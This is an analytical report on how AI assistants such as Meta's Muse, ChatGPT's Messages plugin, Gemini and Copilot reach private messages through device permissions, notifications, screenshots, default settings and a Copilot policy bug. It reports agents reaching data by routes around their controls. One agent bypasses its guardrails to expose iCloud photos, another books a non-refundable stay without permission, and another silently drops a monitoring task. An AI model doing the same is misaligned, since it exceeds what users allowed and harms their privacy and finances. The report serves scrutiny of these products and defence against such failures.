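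Half of the evidence should be on Aten's Mac. macOS keeps its permission decisions in two databases. *macOS Privacy Permissions*, the page for a tool called tcc-viewer that displays these decisions, advertises a timeline of when the user granted each permission. An entry for Muse under Full Disk Access would confirm Johnson's conclusion. The databases are less useful for establishing the order of events, because macOS normally keeps only the latest decision for each app and permission. If Aten turned the permission on and then off, the entry would probably show only when he turned it off.

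The Mac's general system log has more detail about individual permission checks, but macOS deletes old entries to save space, often within days or weeks. Unless Aten saved a copy in September, the relevant entries are probably gone. Since version 15.4, macOS has also been able to report permission events to security software as they happen, according to another title in Tsai's list. Those reports would give an exact history, but only if such software was already running, which is more common on company machines than on a columnist's own Mac.

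North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* notes that programs running inside Terminal share its Full Disk Access, so Mac owners who have given Terminal that permission have another entry to check. In *22nd May 2020*, the programmer Simon Willison (2020) describes installing a second terminal app to avoid this and giving only that app the permission. An app opened in the usual way does not inherit Terminal's access and would trigger the prompt that Reece saw. But macOS remembers the answer, so if Aten had ever agreed to let Muse control Terminal, he might not have seen the prompt again. The permission databases would also show that agreement.

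Meta has the other half of the evidence. Its servers or the Muse app should have recorded when the Messages connector came on and what caused it: a tap by Aten, a default, an update or a command from the agent. They should also have recorded the first sync from Messages and how much it contained. A tap would support the explanations of a forgotten grant or an unclear screen, depending on what the button said. If the connector came on without a tap, Muse was at fault. If macOS recorded the withdrawal of Full Disk Access, the app then restarted, and texts still kept arriving, macOS would have a flaw.

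Aten could recover some of this himself. Muse lets users view its audit trail, and when James had Muse export its own files, the export included logs and memory files. A similar export from Aten's virtual machine might contain a copy of the Messages database, and finding one would nearly rule out the screen as the source of the messages. The export would show who turned on the connector only if the logs included changes to settings.

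Neither side can prove its case alone, because Aten cannot see Meta's servers and Meta cannot see the permission databases on his Mac unless he shares them. Stone's reply, as Heer reports it, gives the conditions for access but not the history of Aten's account. Meta could publish that history if Aten agreed, which would be more convincing than explaining again how the two switches are meant to work.

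Mac users have few ways to protect only their messages. Santa, a tool from North Pole Security, can restrict the Messages folder to Apple's own processes, so that even an app with Full Disk Access cannot open it. But the user has to write a file access rule, which few people trying out a free assistant will do. Gruber took the simpler precaution of keeping Muse off the Mac altogether, comparing it to a stranger at the keyboard. Gruber also denied it access to email, calendar and banking, and admits that without them Muse is "basically just a toy".

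## Signal messages, iCloud photos and bank balances: what Meta's own staff reported

Aten's complaint relied on one person's memory of what happened on one Mac. On 18 November 2026, the news agency Reuters published a larger set of complaints, made by Meta's own employees. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts about Muse doing things its users did not want. Many came from a feedback group where staff report problems to the team building the agent. Reuters also tested one of the complaints with help from staff at Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society.

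In a few of the posts, Muse seems to have read real messages through access the user did not know it had. In others, it sent employees messages that seemed meant for someone else, and Reuters could not find out whether those contained anyone's real data. Permissions explain the Signal messages well but may have nothing to do with the bank balances.

### The reminder on an employee's phone

A Meta employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote in a post. She was sure she had not given Muse access to other apps, and did not recall Muse asking. A colleague said he had also received unprompted chats about apps he had not connected, and had then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

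Meta disputes the phrase "by default". *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) quotes no setting that would settle the matter, but it reports a Meta spokesperson's statement that Android offers notification access for any app and that users must opt in. Both accounts could be true. Muse's setup may have asked for notification access along with several other things, and the colleague may have accepted them all without realizing what this one meant. If he was in a hurry, he could easily have mistaken it for Android's more familiar question about whether an app may *send* notifications. Or he may have had an unusual version of the app, since Meta says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

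### The same request on three devices

Reuters described the employee's post to the staff at Signal and AI Now and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

On an Android phone, Muse took the message text from push notifications, as the colleague had suggested. Ben left this route open when he refused the SMS permission but let the assistant sort his notifications. Google's store rule against obtaining text messages by "alternative methods" might not have helped here, because it covers SMS, and Signal messages are not SMS.

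On an Apple laptop, Muse combined the accessibility and screenshot tools. The accessibility permission presumably let Muse bring Signal to the front and open a conversation. The screenshot then gave the model an image of the messages, which it can read about as easily as text. Apple restricted this use of accessibility in a macOS update the same week.

Constantin's *'An extreme privacy violation'* (2026) reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone. Apple's documents list no permission for either route, so this result is expected. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) cautions that the result applies to the testers' setup and is no guarantee for later versions.

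The testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee in the original complaint had not. A person who types "read my Signal messages" has arguably authorised Muse to find some way of doing it, so the tests show what Muse can read but not what it reads without being asked.

How much this matters depends on the device. An Android app with notification access receives alerts automatically. If Muse could produce the text on request, the app was already receiving it, and the only open question is what the app did with alerts nobody had asked about. The employee's reminder suggests that it passed at least some of them to the agent. On the Mac, a person or program has to trigger a screenshot, so the test is much weaker evidence that Muse takes them unprompted.

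Even so, the Mac result is relevant to Aten's case. Muse may well need both of Stone's conditions, Full Disk Access and the Messages connector, to read the Messages database. But screenshots aren't limited to Signal, so Muse could probably have read an open Messages window the same way with both turned off. When Reece and Johnson investigated, it was only a theoretical possibility that Muse had read Aten's screen. That explanation is now much more plausible, although it still doesn't explain why Aten found the connector on.

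### Why the encryption made no difference

Muse got the sister's message without breaking Signal's encryption or needing the key. The message was encrypted as it crossed the network, but the Signal app on the employee's phone then had to display it. The app gave Android the readable text for a notification, and Android gave a copy to Muse.

People usually choose Signal so that nobody outside a conversation can read it. End-to-end encryption ensures this only if both ends are private, and an assistant on the phone is inside one of them. Muse also does most of its work in Meta's cloud. For it to write a reminder about a Signal message, some part of the alert had to go from the phone to a computer that Meta runs, and then to the language model. That part may have been only the sender's name and the fact that a message was waiting, which is all a reminder needs, but the tests show that Muse could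 also get the message's text.

Some people use Signal, a competitor to Meta's WhatsApp, to keep their conversations from companies like Meta. If they install Muse and accept notification access, Meta's servers can receive their Signal messages in readable form. Signal's disappearing messages setting deletes messages from both phones after a set time, but it would not delete a copy in Muse's memory or chat history.

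Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, had warned of this a year earlier, calling AI agents an existential threat to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025). The employee learned that the message had left Signal only because Muse happened to mention it. If Muse had used the alert silently, for example to improve its notes about her family, she would probably never have found out. Private messages have always depended on the recipient's discretion, and the sister could never have stopped the employee from showing the chat to a friend, but the employee would have known she was doing so.

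### Around the connector switch

Paul reports that on both the Android phone and the laptop, Muse bypassed Meta's Connector tool and relied on permissions it had received during initial setup. "Bypassed" probably overstates how deliberate this was. If there is no working connector for Signal but there is a tool that returns recent notifications, a model trained to complete tasks will try that tool. Unless Meta has instructed it to stay out of apps that lack a connector, nothing would lead it to treat the two tools differently.

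Users therefore think a connector controls access to their data, when it controls only one route to it. Signal's absence from the list of connected apps shows only that Muse has no direct connection to the service, but a user who checks the list will conclude that Muse cannot read Signal. Notification access covers every app that posts alerts, and a screenshot captures whatever is on screen. The operating system's settings hold both permissions, on a different screen from Muse's list and possibly on a different device. Sentinel, which Sheasha says runs in Meta's cloud, does not help with text that Muse collects on the phone or laptop.

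Meta could close most of this gap with ordinary code. Android labels every notification with the app that posted it, so Muse's app could discard alerts from apps the user has not connected before the text leaves the phone. Screen captures are harder to filter because one image can contain several windows, but macOS lets developers exclude chosen apps. These filters would make Muse less useful. Some people presumably like an assistant that notices an unanswered message wherever it arrives, but they could still explicitly turn that feature on.

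The main problem in the employee's case was that Muse reached her data by a route she had not refused. She said she did not recall being asked, which suggests that she also had not understood the setup. No evidence suggests that Muse ignored an Android setting.

### Whose bank balance?

Earlier in November, another employee was using Muse for regular weather and tide updates for fishing. Muse also reported his Capital One balance as $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance as $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse or shared an account with it. "I'm afraid it's sending other's bank info to me," he wrote.

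Colleagues reported similar experiences. Some got unrequested career tips or a follow-up on childcare, and others heard about orders they had never placed. One person was asked about parental control over a child's data. Another got an offer to message the seller of a coffee table, which the employee said was "not my conversation". A post about the coffee table raised the possibility of a "cross-account context leak", in which text from one customer's session ends up in another's.

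Meta says the model made up many of these messages. An engineer on its Superintelligence team told the feedback group that Muse has built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to be hallucinating in response to them. In effect, Meta's software prompts the model to send the user something useful when there may be nothing to report, and the model writes an update that a personal assistant might plausibly send. The engineer said that the inventions "unfortunately bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and mentioned other users who got updates on their Bitcoin balances.

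This is believable. The exact figures don't prove the balances were real, because a language model can produce a balance with cents as easily as a round number. The repeated subjects also count in favour of invention. If text were leaking at random from other people's sessions, one would expect many dull fragments about restaurant bookings and spreadsheets, and relatively few bank balances. However, employees are more likely to report the alarming fragments, so the posts are not a fair sample. The coffee table is harder to judge. A real stranger might have given Muse such a dull, specific errand, but Meta might also have used one like it as an example in the built-in prompts, and models sometimes repeat their examples as if they were real.

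A leak between users is also possible. Meta gives each user a separate virtual machine, but the language model runs on other servers that process text from many users. A fault in how those servers store or route replies could send one person's text to another, even if the virtual machines were well isolated. OpenAI had a similar problem in March 2023, when it took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

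Reuters could not establish whether Muse was showing people other users' information or making it up. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say who confirmed this, and Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters only that "many" of them were. It seems more likely that Muse made up the balances, but that judgement relies largely on the word of Meta, which would be responsible for a leak.

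If Muse invented the balances, it exposed nobody's information. But a user might still rely on a false figure and overdraw an account, or waste time looking for a breach that never happened. Meta could prevent most of this harm by changing the built-in prompts or stopping the model from mentioning accounts it isn't connected to.

If the balances were real, a Meta employee saw a stranger's finances, and no permission setting would have prevented it. This could have happened even if the stranger had read every screen, connected a bank on purpose and restricted Muse to reading. Settings control what an assistant may collect from its own user, and a mix-up between accounts happens after that. The stranger's only protection would have been not to connect the bank. The fault might also have affected any number of other people, most of whom would not know, because someone else would have seen their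 balances.

Meta should be able to tell which it was by searching for the two figures in the text the model received before it wrote the fishing update, if the company still has that text. If the figures are there, they came from somewhere in Meta's systems, and Meta would have to trace them. If they are not, the model almost certainly made them up, unless the mix-up happened when Meta's servers delivered the reply. Neither the employee nor Reuters can run this check. A published account of even one such search would be more persuasive than the general statement that many of the messages were hallucinations.

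Muse's users had already had private material exposed once, by a different route. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in October researchers were able to open 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, some of which included internal company documents. The researchers could read the conversations themselves, so there was no question of whether the model had made them up. A badly protected sharing feature is a different fault from a confusion between live accounts, so the incident does not make the suspected mix-ups more likely to be leaks, though it does make the employees' worry harder to dismiss as fanciful.

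### Birthday photos and a ticket watch

Meta had received complaints of this sort before the public could use Muse. On launch day, 8 September, Paul reported for Reuters on internal posts by employees testing the agent, some written that week. One employee found it so useful on a honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". Others reported what Paul calls serious security flaws.

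In the most worrying of these, somebody asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's iCloud photos. Paul described the incident in a single sentence and did not specify whose photos they were, who saw them or which guardrail failed. The agent may have opened more of the tester's own library than the task needed or, much worse, shown the pictures to somebody who should not have had them. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident.

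The case is weak evidence because it has so little detail, but it resembles the Signal tests. In both, a person gave the agent an ordinary goal, and the agent reached private material by a route that a control should have blocked or that the user had not considered. Few people would expect a request to identify toys in party photos to put a whole photo library at risk.

The same report includes an employee's complaint that Muse at times disabled monitoring "for no apparent reason". The monitoring was a task the employee had given Muse, to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, rather than a safety control. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched the watch off altogether. Nobody's data was at risk. Muse did less in the background than this employee believed, and more than the woman with the Signal reminder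 believed. It didn't make its background activity clear enough for either user to notice except by accident.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had put off a release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the additional work had let it "hit the minimum bar we needed to". Paul also reports that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen by 40% from the previous year because of a surge in AI-driven coding and problems with agents. That figure covers the whole company, not Muse in particular, but a connector switch is only as reliable as the code behind it, and the rise in incidents suggests that code may be less reliable.

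### Meta's reply and the changes since

Roberts called the examples in the November investigation "isolated incidents". He said that Meta tests Muse extensively and updates it continuously, and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta added that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

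The posts don't establish whether the problems were "isolated". Two dozen complaints are few compared with more than 10 million downloads, but they come from one company's staff, who had an internal group for reporting such problems and sometimes used versions that the public did not have. Nobody has counted how often the same thing happens to ordinary users. "Isolated" may be fair for the bank balances. It is a poor description of the Signal finding, which was caused by a permission that works the same way for everyone who grants it. Staff at Signal and AI Now got the same result, and they probably didn't have Meta's internal builds.

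The claim about explicit permission is accurate in a narrow sense. Android and macOS grant this access only if the user agrees, and two confirmations on a Mac are more than many apps require. But the user agrees to "notification access" or "screen recording", terms that don't mention Signal. Meta also tells people that they have full control over which apps Muse connects to, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has cited that control when rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. A user who relies on that promise will check the connectors, but they did not control what Muse read in the tests.

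According to Constantin, another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If so, either Sentinel found a rule that covered the booking or the check failed. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, so an ordinary customer might have had to pay for the stay.

Roberts said Meta had already addressed many of the apparent account mix-ups. Meta does not appear to have announced any change to how Muse gets notification access on Android. Most of the changes that followed came from other companies. Besides Apple's update, Signal announced on 20 November that it would block screenshots of its app on iOS 27 by default. On Android, Signal now automatically turns on its "Screen security" setting when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen, according to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026).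 Signal had taken a similar step in 2025 against Recall, a Microsoft feature that captures what is on a Windows screen. Users can switch the new protection off, but Signal warns that doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

Signal aimed these measures mainly at the assistants that Apple and Google build into their systems. They block screenshots, so they do not close the route that Muse used on Android, which was through notifications. Whittaker calls the measures incomplete because agents can still reach content stored in a device's files. Reuters' *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026) reports that Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for more concrete ways to keep agents away from sensitive data. For now, an Android app can keep a message from every program with notification access only by leaving the text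 out of the notification, which also prevents the user from reading it there.

Signal already offers that choice in its notification settings, where a user can hide just the message text or the sender's name too. An Android user who wants to keep Muse but not let it see Signal can do this, or can withdraw Muse's notification access in the phone's settings. The second option is more thorough because it covers every app. Neither option appears in Muse's list of connectors, where a worried user would probably look first.

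## ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin and the people who were never asked

The disputes over Muse were about whether the user had agreed. That question mostly doesn't arise with OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin, released on 20 August 2026, which lets ChatGPT read and send text messages on a Mac. The plugin does nothing until the Mac's owner installs it and grants several permissions, which is hard to do by accident. But OpenAI doesn't ask the other people in the owner's conversations for their consent.

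### What the plugin can do

The plugin is part of the ChatGPT desktop app and runs only on Macs with Apple processors. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), people use it through ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It can search and read iMessage, SMS and RCS (a newer standard for texts between iPhones and Android phones) conversations, and write and send replies. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists requests OpenAI suggests, such as finding birthdays in messages and adding them to the calendar. The plugin can also summarise whom a person talks to and what about. In *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*, The Next Web considers this far more revealing than help with writing a text.

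*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that users must grant Full Disk Access, the accessibility permission and permission to use AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac apps. Full Disk Access opens the message database, along with much else on the Mac, and the other two presumably let ChatGPT operate the Messages app. Proton, a privacy company that sells a rival assistant, points out that a later update could start reading email or Safari history without asking again, and advises users to withdraw the permission whenever they aren't using the plugin.

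OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT doesn't index a user's messages and reads them only when a request specifically calls for it. This is a tighter limit than Meta describes for Muse, which keeps checking its sources for changes. However, Work tasks can repeat on a schedule, so if the plugin is available to them, a user could ask once and have ChatGPT read new messages every morning.

By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each message and its recipients before sending. If the user instead chooses "Always allow sending to this chat", a friend in that chat might get replies that no human has read. iClarified (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this setting removes the final review. It also describes a known issue with the confirmation when a task has "Full access" or its approval prompts are otherwise off. The Next Web makes the stronger claim that certain tasks disable the prompt.

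### What leaves the Mac

OpenAI says the plugin runs locally and stores message content on the user's computer by default. But ChatGPT's models run in data centres, so any text they need for an answer has to go there, even if OpenAI doesn't keep it afterwards. OpenAI's statement is easy to misread as a promise that messages never leave the Mac. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, had to correct its first description of how OpenAI processes this data. When the plugin launched, The Next Web complained that OpenAI had not specified which parts of a conversation it sends for processing.

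Retention is also unclear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a general help page, warns that OpenAI may keep "messages and task context" in the cloud even for tasks that run on the user's own computer. "Messages" probably means what the user and ChatGPT write to each other, which could include an answer that quotes a friend's text. The two statements are compatible if the Messages database stays on the Mac but OpenAI keeps some of the chat about it in the cloud. Proton says that conversations a user chooses to save on OpenAI's servers stay there until the user deletes them, that deletion takes up to 30 days, and that OpenAI can keep data longer for legal or security reasons.

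OpenAI says in its release notes that regular chats follow the account's model-improvement preferences, which control whether chats are used for training. According to Proton, training is on by default for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts. Only the user can turn it off, not the friends whose texts enter a chat. Proton concludes that those texts can become training material if the chat is on one of the personal plans. That is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's general policy, but OpenAI's statements about the plugin don't directly confirm it.

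### One grant, 200 contacts

Suppose Ben installs the plugin on the day it is released. His Mac holds ten years of messages from 200 contacts, each of whom sent him one a week on average. That makes 104,000 messages. If he replied equally often, the archive holds 208,000 messages by 201 people, and Ben's consent gives the plugin access to all of them.

The archive also exposes people who aren't Ben's contacts. If his group chats include 50 of them, it contains their messages. If each contact has mentioned two people who appear nowhere else in the archive, that adds another 400, who may never have sent Ben anything. Including his contacts, Ben has made a decision for 650 other people.

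None of Ben's contacts could have refused. In theory, they could have stopped texting him, but they had no reason to. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than six years into Ben's archive, and his contacts had written about 65,000 of their messages by then. Some may have lost touch with him since, and a few may have died.

ChatGPT may not read everything that Ben's permission exposes. OpenAI gives one of the models in Work, GPT-6.1 Sol, a default limit of 500,000 tokens, or word fragments. At 15 tokens a message, Ben's archive comes to about 3.1 million tokens, so the model would have to search it or read it in portions. But Ana's whole thread with Ben, about 1,040 messages over ten years, would use only 3% of the limit, so the model could read all of it to answer one question.

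Refusing every assistant does not improve Ana's own position. If she also writes to 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of using a plugin like this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

### Ben's side of the argument

People have always been free to keep the letters they receive, reread them and show one to a friend for advice. Ben could already search his messages for the word "biopsy" without asking Ana. If he needed permission from everyone in the archive, any one of 650 people could stop him from using a new tool on his own correspondence. The same rule would seem to forbid cloud backups, spam filters and software that reads messages aloud to a blind person, since they all process other people's words.

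Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation first thought the plugin sounded like a "privacy nightmare", but he calls it a problem of human trust more than of technology. He argues that a contact could always have taken a screenshot and stored it with any cloud provider, and that the important question is whether that person will respect the sender's privacy. Wire, which sells a secure messaging service, says apps have been able to read decrypted messages on a user's device for years.

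The security expert Paul Walsh disagrees. He told Sataua that the plugin is "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. He distinguishes it from taking a screenshot, which he says breaks a friend's trust, because installing the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, sees a significant risk but finds "spyware" slightly too strong because the feature is off by default and the user has to allow it.

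Richardson is right that "spyware" is the wrong word, because spyware deceives the owner of the device and Ben knows what he installed. Walsh's distinction is less clear than it sounds, because ChatGPT reads the messages only when Ben asks, and he is as responsible for that request as he would be for a screenshot. The better objection is that practical limits on what Ben could share used to protect his friends, and the plugin removes most of them.

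One of those limits was effort. Copying each of his contacts' messages into ChatGPT, at ten seconds apiece, would take Ben about 289 hours, so in practice he would never have done it. In a Jerusalem Post opinion piece, *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, Esti Peshin points out that a screenshot is a single message somebody decided to share, while the plugin can go back through the whole written record of a relationship. Ben also knows what is in his screenshot, but after a search he may not know which messages ChatGPT read to produce its answer.

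## Settings changed or not honoured by the provider: Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot

ChatGPT's plugin cannot read texts without permissions that macOS enforces. Google's Gemini has no comparable barrier to a Gmail inbox, nor does Microsoft's Copilot to a work mailbox, because the company that runs the assistant also stores the mail and writes the code behind the settings. Critics accuse Google of changing what one setting did and of turning Gemini on in Gmail without asking, but Google denies wrongdoing. Microsoft admitted in early 2026 that Copilot's code had failed to apply a rule.

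### The activity setting and the notice of July 2025

In late June 2025, Google emailed Android users to say that from 7 July Gemini would "help you use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp, and Utilities", whether the Gemini Apps Activity setting was on or off. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) reported that the wording left people unsure whether Gemini would access these apps even if they had opted out.

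They had some reason to think of the activity setting as an opt-out, because at the time, as 9to5Google explains, turning it off also disabled the four app connections in the email. The setting mainly controls record-keeping. While it is on, which is the default, Google stores a person's chats with Gemini, may have human reviewers read them, and uses them to improve its products. While it is off, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours. Anyone who turned it off to avoid the record-keeping therefore could not have Gemini place a call or set a timer, until Google stopped the setting from blocking those apps on 7 July.

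Google told Android Authority that "this update is good for users", because they could now send a message through Gemini without Google reviewing the chat or training on it. In *Google clears the air about that Gemini email* (2025), the site accepted this and called it a relief. Google also said that users could disconnect the apps at any time. Arntz's *No thanks*, an article for the security firm Malwarebytes, quotes a fuller version of the clarification, in which Google promised that Gemini would have no access to information from a disconnected app, whatever the activity setting.

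Users who had turned the setting off to keep their chats out of Google's training data gained a feature and lost nothing. But those who had turned it off to keep Gemini away from their phone's messaging apps lost a protection that had worked until then. To restore it, they had to find another switch, and the email didn't clearly explain where it was. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now read your WhatsApp chats without you knowing* (2025) reports that the email promised that features people had already turned off would "remain off". A person with the activity setting off could easily have taken that as reassurance, because the features were already off for them.

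TechRadar's title goes too far, though. Google says in its WhatsApp help page that Gemini cannot read or summarise a user's WhatsApp history, or any message directly in the app. Gemini can place calls and send messages there, but it reads incoming messages from notifications, through a separate connection that Google used to call Utilities and now apparently calls Device assistance. EFF, the American digital-rights group, found that Gemini doesn't have notification access by default. If Ben grants that access, disconnecting WhatsApp will not revoke it, as Google warns on its help page. The promise that Arntz quotes is therefore too broad, because notifications remain a separate route to messages, as they were for Muse and Signal.

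Google has since renamed the activity setting Keep Activity, and turning it off gives less privacy than the 2025 statement suggested. On its Gemini privacy page, Google (2026) says that it still uses chats held with the setting off to respond and to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". This may be consistent with the earlier statement, if Google meant only that nobody would review chats to improve the models. The setting also doesn't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. EFF adds that only Google's policy appears to stop it from looking at chats during the 72 hours, since no technical limit does.

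### Thele v. Google

Google says turning off Keep Activity still stops the Gemini app from accessing Gmail. But Gmail has its own Gemini features, which have a separate control called "smart features".

In November 2025, two Google users filed a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google LLC*, in a federal court in California. They allege that Google used to make Gemini opt-in for Gmail, Chat (its messaging service) and Meet (its video calls), then turned it on by default, so users had to find the setting to turn it off. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes their claim that Google uses Gemini to exploit "the entire recorded history of its users' private communications", including attachments. They sued under California's wiretapping law, among other laws.

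Google denies wrongdoing. In January 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, it argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone accessed their data or that they suffered harm. Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July 2026. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking". They had listed the kinds of financial and medical information that Gemini could have accessed, but could not identify any that it had accessed. They also had not noticed any sign that it had done so, such as a targeted advertisement or a personalised suggestion.

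Wise gave them 21 days to amend the complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had filed a new version, which again accuses Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in. The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. No judge has decided whether Google switched Gemini on without consent, because the July ruling addressed only whether the two plaintiffs had shown an injury.

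Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies in such suits, expects the reasoning to matter in other AI cases, where plaintiffs will have to allege what a tool did, not just what it could have done. That rule is sensible for most lawsuits but hard to satisfy here, because the records of what Gemini opened are on Google's servers and users see only what Gemini shows them. Wise also refused to consider an order against Google, partly because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by "disabling the feature". The two plaintiffs can do so because they know about the feature, but their complaint describes people who don't know about it.

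### The false alarm about training

A week or so after the suit, a different claim about Gmail spread much further. On 19 November 2025 the blogger Dave Jones posted that Gmail users "have been automatically OPTED IN" to let Google train AI models on their messages and attachments, and told them to turn off smart features in two places. TechSpot traces the claim to the wording of the settings, which ask users to let Google use their information to personalise their experience. Malwarebytes published a similar warning the next day. (VICE says the uproar began with Malwarebytes, but Jones's post is older.)

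Google replied on 21 November that it had changed nobody's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* reproduces the statement. A day later, Malwarebytes corrected its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025). It blamed the way Google had rewritten and repositioned the settings for misleading "a lot of people (including us)". The correction was incomplete, because the article still tells readers further down to turn off both settings "or AI training may continue".

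Jones and Malwarebytes had confused reading an email with training a model on it. Google clearly denied training on Gmail content, but the denial covered only that. Google uses chats in the Gemini app to improve its models while Keep Activity is on, and its statement did not address what happens when such a chat quotes an email.

The denial also left open whether smart features were on by default, the question closest to the one in *Thele*. Google says users have to opt in. Malwarebytes found that people's experiences varied, and TechRadar's *Panic over* mentions users who said the setting was already on.

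Google and its critics could both be partly right. Google's help page for smart features lists what these settings allow, including adding flights from Gmail to the calendar, tracking an order, and using Gemini to refer to Drive files from within Gmail. Someone who agreed years ago so that flights would appear in their calendar may find that the same consent now covers a language model. Google could add Gemini to the list and still truthfully say that it had changed nobody's setting. Nobody has shown that this happened to the *Thele* plaintiffs.

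### When doing nothing counts as consent

Providers have a reasonable case for leaving some features on by default. Few people would search a settings page to turn on a spam filter, and asking users about every feature would encourage them to approve requests without thinking, which Meta's executives worried about. Google says that WhatsApp works in Gemini automatically "to help you quickly get started", subject to the phone's own permissions. Someone who asks Gemini to text a friend on WhatsApp presumably wants it to have access to the app.

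A default leaves the same record whether the user thought about it and agreed or never opened the settings page. When the consumer group Which? checked the phone it was using for an article, it found Gemini linked to WhatsApp, Spotify, the stock Messages app and Google's Workspace apps, among others. The owner can't tell from this list which links they chose. A default is a weak basis for saying that a user decided something, and it gets weaker as the data gets more private. Few people would object to an assistant that could set timers without asking first, but more would object to one that could access ten years of their email.

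Google bundles Gemini with older Gmail features, so a user who turns smart features off to avoid Gemini may also lose the order tracking and calendar entries they have used for years.

Changing what an existing setting does is harder to defend than the default itself, because it affects people who did make a choice. Anyone who had Gemini Apps Activity off in June 2025 had found the setting and turned it off. Google could have left the four app connections off for those users and asked them the first time they tried to send a message. It already does this for WhatsApp: according to its WhatsApp page, a user who asks Gemini to send a message when the app isn't connected gets the option to connect it. According to the same page, people who moved from the older Google Assistant with a setting called Personal Results off may have to connect WhatsApp themselves. Google was apparently willing to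 respect that earlier refusal, and doing the same for the activity setting would have required one tap from each user.

In a 2026 notice to administrators, Microsoft announced a control that limits Copilot's use of email from outside the organisation. The control is off by default, so Copilot keeps using such email until an administrator turns it on.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Microsoft's office software, such as Outlook and Word, and its chat feature can search an employee's email and documents. Employers can restrict this with sensitivity labels and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy. An employee or an automatic rule labels an email, for example as "Confidential", and an administrator writes a policy that tells Copilot to ignore anything with that label. The policy is essential because a label alone doesn't keep content out of Copilot Chat,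 according to Microsoft's documentation, as reported in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026).

Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the policy should work. The writer sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, so even a working policy may reveal that a confidential email exists.

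In early 2026 the policy failed for two Outlook folders, Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails there. Microsoft called the cause a "code issue". Other folders, including the inbox, don't seem to have been affected, but Copilot may still have been able to read incoming mail quoted in replies. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that it could read whole threads in the affected folders. If a lawyer's reply quoted a client's confidential email, for example, the client's words were in Sent Items too.

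Customers reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, and a log seen by The Stack shows that it identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of recording the problem. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout to the remaining customers, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. The fault therefore lasted at least four weeks for those customers, and possibly longer, because Microsoft has not made clear whether the fault began on 21 January or was only noticed then.

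Microsoft says the fault gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot showed the summaries to the person who asked, who could already open the emails in Outlook. If this is right, and no source contradicts it, the fault did not show one employee's confidential email to another, which makes it much less serious than the suspected mix-ups between Muse accounts.

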